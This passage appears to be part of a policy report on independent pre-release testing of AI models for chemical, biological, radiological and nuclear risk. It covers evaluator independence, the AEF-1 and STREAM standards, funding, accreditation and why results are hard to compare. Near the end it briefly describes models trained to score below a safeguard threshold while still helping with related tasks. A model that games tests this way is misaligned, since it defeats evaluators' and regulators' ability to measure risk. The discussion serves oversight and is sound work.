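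The developer also affects the scope of the test by deciding how much time the evaluator gets and which version of the model it tests. SecureBio cut back its work on Astra to fit the days available. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A short deadline can benefit the developer even if it never asks for a favourable result, because the evaluator will drop the slower parts of its work.

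Payment is a more obvious source of influence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator can come to depend on free tokens much as it would on a fee.

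The prospect of future access probably influences evaluators more than money does. A group that specialises in pre-release assessments can't do its main work if developers stop inviting it. METR disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, but that it stands by its conclusions. According to a reader's comment on the report, a footnote acknowledges that companies could leave the process silently at any time, and that METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR deserves credit for disclosing these terms, but a report written this way is less useful to an official deciding which company to worry about.

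After the test, the developer may review the evaluator's draft. It can remove trade secrets, but it can also press for softer wording or, as OpenAI did with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, insist on approving the text. The developer then decides what to include in its own system card, and a confidentiality agreement can prevent the evaluator from publishing a separate account. In the worst case, nobody outside the two organisations learns that the test took place.

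### What AEF-1 asks, and how SecureBio applies it

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is evaluators' own attempt to limit this influence. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes SecureBio, and has a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, SecureBio and the AI research non-profit Transluce were among the first to use AEF-1.

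The standard prohibits some ties and requires evaluators to disclose others. Under section 2.2, the developer under test, which the standard calls the "system provider", must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, including equity stakes (item three) and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor (item five). An evaluator can meet section 2.4 and still have a conflict, because disclosing a tie doesn't remove it.

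SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published how it applies each part. The table lists SecureBio's main commitments and what an outsider can confirm about each.

| Part of the standard | SecureBio's commitment | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Ask for versions without filters or safety training, and say publicly if access was insufficient | The versions and dates, if the developer publishes them too |
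| Conflicts of interest | Disclose whether it took money, refuse payment that depends on results, and let no developer control its work | That it made the disclosure, but not the contract |
| Freedom of analysis | Choose the methods and control the interpretation in its own reports | Whether its report differs from the developer's summary |
| Methods and results | Publish the tests, settings, scores and access period | Whether the conclusions follow from the scores |
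| Sensitive information | Redact only hazards and protected intellectual property, and say whether this affects the conclusions | That something is missing, but not what it was |

SecureBio accepts money from some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment, and does other assessments without payment. Payment that only covers costs creates a weaker incentive than profit, but staff whose salaries come from these contracts still have a reason to want the next one. SecureBio says it discloses which arrangement applied in every public report, but readers can't confirm that payment doesn't depend on the results unless they see the contract. SecureBio could have an accountant examine its contracts each year and publish a short statement, while keeping the commercial details private.

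SecureBio controls how its findings are interpreted only in its own reports, because a developer can summarise them as it likes in a system card. To keep its findings from being taken out of context, SecureBio publishes a separate report or statement alongside the company's. This is the most useful protection for readers, because they can compare the two accounts. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI described the safeguards more favourably than SecureBio did.

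However, SecureBio promises a separate publication only when it considers disclosure appropriate. Biosecurity gives it good reasons to withhold some reports, but readers can't tell how many assessments ended without a public one. SecureBio could add every assessment it begins to a public list once the model is on sale, even if the results must stay private. METR already labels its published assessments as either partnerships with a company or work with no company involvement. Its 2025 reports on two DeepSeek models are in the second group, which shows that an evaluator can avoid many of these pressures by testing a model after its release.

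SecureBio also promises to publish corrections and to record dated changes to its practices. Readers can easily check over time whether it keeps these promises. An evaluator that admits mistakes in its published work gives readers some reason to trust the work they can't see.

### The gaps in AEF-1

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 is Bak-Coleman's (2026) blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which compares the standard with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science. One objection is that the standard's question about employment covers only people who work for a developer during the evaluation, not those who have just left, recently finished a consulting job, or have an offer pending. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

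Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

- In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the answer to the question on simultaneous employment was still "No".
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its report on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the model.
- A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

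None of these cases shows that a tie changed a result. The first also counts partly in the evaluators' favour, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment. The general duty to disclose conflicts seems to have brought the talks to light when the specific question did not. Still, someone who read only the checklist would have got the wrong impression. The Forum could fix this by adding questions about the past four years and about pending offers.

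Competitors are a harder problem because Section 2.2 prohibits control by the developer under test but doesn't expressly prohibit control by a rival, which might benefit from a harsh report. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work for that reason alone. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

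American heart associations restrict voting on the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company whose product competes with one under review may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. CBRN evaluators could adapt this rule. A chemist with a conflict of interest could help write questions, while others grade the answers and decide what the report concludes. This would let evaluators use scarce expertise while limiting the conflict's influence.

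Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Undisclosed stakes matter most when an evaluator depends on one or two donors. A donor who provides a small part of the budget has little power over the evaluator, whatever stakes they hold.

The Forum's members also have close ties to one another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that one person has been METR's chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser at Transluce. He traces much of the field's money to philanthropy associated with effective altruism, a movement that prioritizes existential risks. These ties don't give a developer influence over a test, but two evaluators with the same funders and advisers may share assumptions about which risks matter, so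 their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

METR has responded to questions about its ties to AI companies by disclosing them. It told readers that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. It also says that it decides its own methods and takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, apart from access and free use of products. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the Forum, agreed with critics that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now", but he considers evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety.

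Disclosure rules cannot remove evaluators' fear of losing future access, as Bak-Coleman also says. To address that fear for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It would also let evaluators speak to a company's board without going through management, and would limit redactions to a fixed period and a few specified interests.

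The letter also says that embedded evaluation organisations should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools seems to breach this condition, if it counts as significant. Bak-Coleman notes that embedded evaluators resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. But the nuclear regulator employs those inspectors, so the plant can't replace them with friendlier ones.

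### Who should pay

An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first instalment. According to the article, philanthropy has helped fill the funding gap so far but is too unpredictable and small to support the field.

A pooled fund would reduce the income an evaluator risks by offending any one company. If three developers each provide a third of an evaluator's income, one critical report puts a third of its budget at risk. With a pooled fund, a criticized developer would have to persuade the other contributors to cut the evaluator off. But the contributors share an interest in quick, undemanding tests, and the Frontier Model Forum represents them. The fund would be more credible if people from outside the industry chose the evaluators and if companies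 committed their contributions for several years.

Public funding means that developers don't pay the evaluator. AISI is the main example, and its budget has allowed it to hire specialists and repeat its tests on many models. But it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may also be reluctant to publicise a damaging finding, and CAISSI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

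Governments could also give grants to universities and non-profits. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can act as evaluators even if they don't work for an evaluation organisation. Grants to several such groups would make the field less dependent on a single minister or agency. For CBRN work, the government would have to provide secure facilities or access to cleared experts, because a university needs more than money to check an answer against classified information.

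A third approach is to create a market for independent verification. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the proposed FRONTIER Act because it would put oversight outside the laboratories and turn verification into its own field, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. More demand would probably attract more people. But if developers could choose their own verifiers, the ones with the easiest tests would tend to win business. The government could prevent this by assigning verifiers to developers or setting a standard that all verifiers must meet.

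### Registration, accreditation and assurance levels

Registration records who the auditors are and can give the public somewhere to report misconduct. Accreditation goes further by requiring an outside body to confirm that an organisation is fit to do the work. At a workshop covered in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024), Deb Raji, an experienced AI auditor, described the lack of such arrangements. She said auditors had no protection against retaliation, audits and certification had little standardisation, and audited companies faced little accountability.

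General accreditation would provide little evidence of CBRN competence, because an organisation might be excellent at testing for cyberattacks and have nobody who can grade a chemistry answer. An accrediting body could borrow proficiency testing from medical and chemical laboratories, which analyse samples whose contents the organiser already knows. A CBRN evaluator would grade answers from AI models that an expert panel had already marked, and would need to pass separately in each of the four fields. Radiological and nuclear accreditation would be the hardest to set up, because the same few specialists would have to be both examiners and candidates.

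Accreditation can also keep out small non-profits and university groups, even if they know more science, when its fees and paperwork suit large consulting firms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk and do more to protect AI companies than people. A company certified by an undemanding auditor could more easily dismiss a critical report from anyone else.

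AI Assurance Levels describe how deeply an auditor has looked. The four levels range from time-limited audits (AAL-1) to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor (AAL-4). They come from *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper published alongside the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that wants outside audits of frontier AI to become universal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards.

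According to a summary by the security firm RockCyber, AAL-1 should be the minimum for all frontier AI, and the leading developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. The two higher levels are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, so auditors still have to trust some of what the company gives them. For instance, a CBRN evaluator may have no way to confirm that a supposedly unrestricted model has lost all its trained refusals, or that the model it tested is the one customers will get.

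Reporting the level with the results would help readers judge a clean finding. Evaluators would have to state separately who paid for the work and whether the graders knew any radiation physics.

### What current rules require

NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required third-party evaluations or set how extensive they should be. This is consistent with Illinois's SB 315, which requires a yearly audit that covers only compliance. The auditor doesn't have to run any CBRN tests, but if compliance includes following the developer's own safety policy, the auditor may be able to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised in that policy. The developer hires the auditor, so it still has influence over who does the work and who gets hired again.

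California's proposed AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state. Virginia is studying verification bodies, an idea that Fathom has promoted through legislation elsewhere. Neither would lead directly to a CBRN test, because enrolment affects who may audit and a study imposes no duties on developers.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. That assessment could cover CBRN safeguards, but a company could apparently keep its promise without commissioning an outside test of what its model can do. Anthropic's contract with Accenture might well satisfy the pledge, even though the two companies do other business together.

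The EU's code of practice comes closest to covering CBRN testing, because it names CBRN among the systemic risks that signatories must assess and provides for independent external evaluators. But signing is voluntary, and the code makes an exception for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. This exception could matter greatly in the nuclear and radiological fields. Its effect will depend on what counts as qualified, which the EU's AI Office discussed at a workshop described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Strict criteria could leave developers with nobody to appoint, while loose ones could let them appoint a firm without CBRN specialists.

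## Which standards exist, and why are results still hard to compare?

Even a qualified, independent evaluator can publish a score that can't be compared with other evaluators' scores. Four kinds of standard could help. A reporting standard lists what evaluators must disclose about a test, and a running standard covers how they choose prompts, settings and graders. An interpretation standard would establish what a result is evidence of. A threshold would define how serious a result must be to require action, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

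CBRN evaluators have a detailed reporting standard for chemistry and biology benchmarks, and some general guidance on running tests, much of it still in draft. There seems to be no agreed standard for interpreting results, and no threshold that developers and governments share. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard on independence, provides neither.

### How STREAM grades a report

The reporting standard is STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Its eight authors include staff of METR, SecureBio, Stanford HAI and GovAI, a research institute for AI policy. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for analysing reports of CBRN tests, and consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI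 companies.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability in question, and which scores would rule the ability in or out |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and token limits |
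| Model performance | 3 | The average score, its uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were and how long they had, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | What result would have changed the conclusion, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

On each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point for also meeting a stricter one. For elicitation, a developer meets the minimum by listing its methods, such as search tools or picking the best of several answers. Full credit also requires details such as the limits on tokens and time and, if possible, examples of the prompts.

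Not every criterion applies to every test. Six concern graders, so they don't apply to multiple-choice tests. Three of the baseline criteria are for tests with a human baseline and two are for tests without one. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline therefore has 20 applicable criteria. If a report fully met five of them, partly met six and missed nine, it would earn 8 points out of 20. Saying only that it met 11 of 20 criteria "at least partly" would make it sound better.

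The information has to be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper, because readers should be able to find all the evidence in one place. Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing credit if they share them with an independent body such as AISI and that body vouches for them in the report.

STREAM measures only how fully a developer describes a test. A thorough description of a bad test would score well, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The standard covers only benchmarks, though an appendix offers preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Red-team exercises would need their own criteria. Radiological and nuclear tests seem to have no equivalent standard. Writing a version of the checklist for those fields might be fairly easy, but many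 of the answers would be secret, so readers would depend much more on the outside body that vouches for those answers.

### What three model reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by three of STREAM's authors, applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM, so the developers could not have written them to satisfy it.

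The researchers looked for the best reporting on each of 23 criteria. For 16 of them, at least one report met the minimum, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. No report met the minimum on the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. A redacted example question would have helped most with private tests. Anthropic, for instance, described one of its tests as 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers can't tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan.

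All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Only Google gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human experts' scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. Without both, readers can't tell whether a model beat the experts by more than chance.

The o3 report also shows how much the answer format can matter. On OpenAI's version of VCT, in which the model picks one correct answer, o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. On the harder select-all version that SecureBio recommends, o3 later scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling, so a reader of the o3 report would have missed a real improvement. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report.

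The researchers' own comparison has the same problem. To show what a human baseline adds, they placed expert scores beside Gemini's on six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But on VCT, the experts took a harder version than Gemini did. The researchers disclose this in a caption, and readers who skip it won't know that the VCT scores come from different versions of the test.

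Two researchers independently graded most of the tests against STREAM, and all three then settled disagreements. For Gemini, one person did the first round alone. The companies had a chance to object before publication. The researchers accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently. They chose these reports partly because the reports were more detailed than most, so other developers were probably doing worse at the time.

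They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But OpenAI's 2026 summary of SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol left out which model version received each score, a detail that STREAM requires.

### What the guidance on running tests covers

The main US document on running tests is NIST AI 800-2, which the centre now called CAISSI released as a draft on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary guidance for technical staff, including those at third-party evaluators. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. In July, *Best Practice*, the NAAIMES guidance discussed earlier, still referred evaluators to the draft for detail.

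The NAAIMES guidance isn't binding either. The EU's code of practice comes closest to an obligation. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories must show that their evaluations are internally valid (the method supports the result), externally valid (the result holds outside the test) and reproducible. None of these requirements gives evaluators a procedure to follow.

NAAIMES recommends that evaluators define the ability they are measuring before they choose a benchmark, and explain why the tasks measure it. During the test, they should keep every input and output, and record the model version, the settings, the exact version of the test code, and whether safeguards were on. They should also name the company that ran the model, because the same open-weight model can perform differently on different companies' servers.

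Evaluators should always mark every model's answers in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings for every model depends on the purpose of the test. Identical prompts make it easy to see the effect of changing the model, but a prompt that suits one model may make another look incapable. Tailoring the prompts makes the test fairer to each model, but the scores then also reflect how much effort the evaluators put into each one. A CBRN evaluator trying to find the most a model can do will usually have to tailor the prompts. It should then publish the hours spent on each model, so that readers comparing two models can see whether one received much more work than the other.

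How evaluators combine repeated attempts also changes what a score means. If a model has a 30% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has an 83% chance of completing it at least once in five. The 83% figure is relevant to an attacker who can recognise a correct answer, but a beginner can't tell which of the five answers to use, so their chance of success is closer to 30%. NAAIMES advises evaluators to choose and document a method that fits the ability being tested.

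In comments on NIST's draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy alone is insufficient and that reliability should be a main objective of evaluation. In CBRN work, the novices in the Active Site trial often got wrong advice from the models, and an average score doesn't show whether a model errs at random or gets the same step wrong every time.

The NAAIMES guidance leaves out most of what is distinctive about CBRN testing. It excludes uplift studies, expert assessment, safeguard tests, the interpretation of results and advice on building a test. It suggests that most evaluators begin by surveying public benchmarks, but this won't help much in the radiological domain.

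NIST has started to address one of these gaps. On 24 November 2026, it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term in CAISSI's new name), inviting comments on a draft about uplift studies. Comments are open until 22 February, so evaluators planning a study now will have to work without a final version.

### Shared terms and the NTI working group

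Evaluators also need shared names for their tests. The Frontier Model Forum's preliminary taxonomy for AI and biology, published in 2024, classifies evaluations by method and domain, but these categories miss some important differences. For example, two red-team exercises on virology would be classified the same way even if one tested the model's knowledge and the other tested whether its filters worked.

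NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, plan to build on such classifications through their working group. Their version would sort evaluations by purpose and by the thing tested, and would state what the findings can establish. This is part of a larger programme with four lines of work:

- On comparability, the group will work out which settings evaluators have to keep the same and which they only have to report.
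- On biological risk, it will match tests to published accounts of how an attack might proceed. It will separate help that lets a beginner start from help that lets a capable group do more.
- On validation, it will examine whether published tests measure what they are supposed to, whether scores hold up across runs and graders, and how they relate to uplift studies.
- On decisions, it will specify what further evidence each type of finding needs.

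The first products should include the taxonomy, a research agenda and a reporting template. The group covers general-purpose models and specialised biological models, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. It won't certify evaluations or decide whether a model is safe to release.

A second template could cause confusion if its fields differ from STREAM's. According to AISI, government evaluators in the international network agree that templates help but haven't agreed on how flexible they should be. SecureBio's involvement in both efforts is one reason to expect some consistency. Its staff co-wrote STREAM, and it gives the working group technical input. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but the resulting fields may suit SecureBio's kind of test better than a chemist's. The working group doesn't publish its membership, so outsiders can't check who contributed.

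### One model, two scores

Good reporting can explain why two groups get different scores on the same test. In an invented example, two groups put the same 200 chemistry questions to the same model. Group A reports a score of 68% and Group B reports 41%. The reporting fields show that neither group made a mistake, though an official who saw only the scores might suspect that one did.

| Reporting field | Group A | Group B |
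|---|---|---|
| Model version | Identical | Identical |
| Reasoning setting | Maximum | Medium |
| Tools | Web search | None |
| Questions refused | 40 | 40 |
| Treatment of refusals | Left out | Counted as wrong |
| Correct answers | 109 | 82 |
| Published score | 109 of 160 (68%) | 82 of 200 (41%) |

The treatment of refusals is the easiest difference to remove, because removing it requires no new runs. If Group B also left out the 40 refused questions, its score would be 82 out of 160, or 51%. This change accounts for 10 of the 27 points.

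Apart from chance, the reasoning setting and the search tool must explain most of the other 17 points, but the published fields don't show how much each contributed. Group B would have to rerun the test to measure each effect. Suppose maximum reasoning without search gives 58%, search with medium reasoning gives 57%, and the two together give 68%. Maximum reasoning alone would then add about 7 points and search alone about 6. The other 4 would appear only when the model has both, perhaps because it uses search results better when it has more time to reason. With only 160 questions, a 4-point difference could also be chance.

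This is why one of STREAM's criteria covers results under other test conditions. Developers can meet the minimum by saying that they ran no such tests, but then readers can't tell how much each difference in conditions contributes to a gap like this one. An attacker can usually turn on search and choose the highest reasoning setting, so Group A's settings are more relevant to risk. Testing a version without trained refusals would show more of what the model knows about the 40 refused questions, although it isn't a perfect substitute. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals can damage other abilities.

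Now suppose Group C tests the same model with Group A's settings but different questions, which it also describes as practical chemistry. It reports every field and gets 68% as well. Group A tests whether the model can find the mistake in a written method, while Group C tests whether it can work out what to do next when an experiment is going wrong. The next model scores 80% on Group A's test and still 68% on Group C's.

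Full reporting lets readers rule out the settings as the cause of a difference between two results, but it can't show that the two tests measured the same ability. NTI similarly says that two findings may be enough to compare how well a model did certain tasks, but not to draw the same conclusion about its underlying ability.

Groups A and C could check whether their results are comparable by running the same 20 models on both test sets and seeing whether the rankings match. If the models span several generations, however, the rankings could match just because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Even scores on chemistry and French grammar would probably rise together. A more demanding check would compare models of similar overall ability, or look at whether either score predicts how well people do in a laboratory.

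### Why nobody agrees on what score is too high

McCaslin and colleagues see more consensus on thresholds for chemical and biological abilities than for many other AI risks. The consensus is on how to describe the thresholds, such as giving a novice significant help. There is much less agreement on which test score corresponds to significant help, and developers' policies define "novice" differently.

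Some developers set numerical thresholds. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally and that Anthropic published one for each benchmark. Neither company's report clearly explained what combination of test results would lead to a different decision. The Threshold Exceedance criteria are more explicit, but Amazon helped set them.

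Governments haven't published a numerical threshold either. The confidential US testing framework may contain one for CBRN risks, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House has not disclosed the metrics. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that CAISSI built with Scale AI, has public results but no agreed way to act on them. Scale tested roughly 30 models, and FedScoop reports that they were generally about 50% accurate and the best about 67%. Officials can use these scores to compare models' ability in dual-use chemistry, but they can't tell from them whether 67% is high enough to be alarming.

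Evaluators used to compare models with human experts. Leading models now outscore experts on many written tests, so evaluators increasingly compare each new model with an older one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can produce a ratchet, in which the comparison model keeps getting more capable and obscures how high the absolute level has become. For example, if evaluators treat any gain of less than 6 points as immaterial and six successive models each gain 5, the score rises from 40% to 70% without any release raising concern. CAISSI's comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5 was useful evidence about change, but a series of such comparisons would need a fixed starting point.

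A panel of experts could set an absolute threshold. STREAM suggests the Delphi method, in which panel members give their judgements in several rounds and can revise them after seeing a summary of the others'. The outcome would depend heavily on who sat on the panel. In the Threshold Exceedance study, the operational and technical experts disagreed widely about biology, so a threshold from either group alone would probably not persuade the other.

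NTI's working group plans an exercise in which participants will receive the same finding and decide what they would do about safeguards, deployment and release. If their answers differ, the group will try to find out whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different attackers, or had different rules about how much risk to accept. Better tests could resolve disagreements about how to read the evidence, but not about how much risk to accept, which is a political choice.

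### Standardise now or wait?

Supporters of early standards can point to medicine, where researchers adopted shared guidelines, known as CONSORT, for reporting clinical trials. Researchers could agree to report how many patients dropped out of a trial without first agreeing on how to treat the disease. AI evaluators often write their reports in a hurry, and a checklist makes them less likely to omit the human baseline or the token limit.

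Reporting against these criteria takes a moderate amount of work. A developer that reports ten tests, each with written answers, one kind of grader and a human baseline, has 18 criteria to address for each test and five for the whole report, or 185 entries. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them. A university group with one benchmark might need a day or two if it kept good records, much less time than it takes to write the questions.

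The argument against setting standards early is that the methods are still changing. If evaluators had agreed at the start of 2025 to use the single-answer version of VCT, they would have standardized the version that failed to show o3's improvement over o1. Standards for written tests could also draw money away from agentic tests and human studies, because written tests can more easily comply with a standard.

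In August 2026, NIST (2026) invited comments on another draft, AI 200-2, which takes a more flexible approach than AI 800-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a structured way for organisations to build their own evaluations rather than rely on one-size-fits-all tests. A group testing for CBRN risks could use it to design a test around a particular attacker. But if ten groups each design a test to fit their own purposes, their results may be impossible to compare.

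A fixed test also encourages developers to train for it. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which was a reason to keep DualChem's questions private. His company sells new tests, so he has an interest in saying this, but the problem is real. In CBRN work, training for the test can also lower scores. A developer that must add costly safeguards once its model scores 60% has a reason to make the model fail those questions, by removing the relevant knowledge or teaching it to refuse. The model might then score 55% and still help with closely related tasks.

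These objections are strong against a permanent test with a permanent pass mark but much weaker against a reporting standard, because evaluators can change their questions every year and still disclose how many they asked, which tools the model had and how they counted refusals. STREAM has a version number and is meant to be revised. The remaining danger is that developers fill in the fields without telling readers much. STREAM tries to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key.

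Under STREAM, a developer gets credit for stating which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered those thresholds in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body. This makes it harder to move a threshold after seeing the score, but the developer can still choose a better test for its next model.

Scores also become harder to compare when the questions change. NIST's blind testing programme will keep adding datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, and private CBRN tests will need new questions as old ones leak or become too easy. A score of 60% on this year's edition may not mean the same as 60% on last year's. Evaluators can correct for this by running an old model on both editions. If it scored 50% last year and gets 44% on the new questions under the same settings,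 the new edition is about 6 points harder for a model at that level. This works only if the developer still gives evaluators access to the same version of the old model, with the same safeguards.
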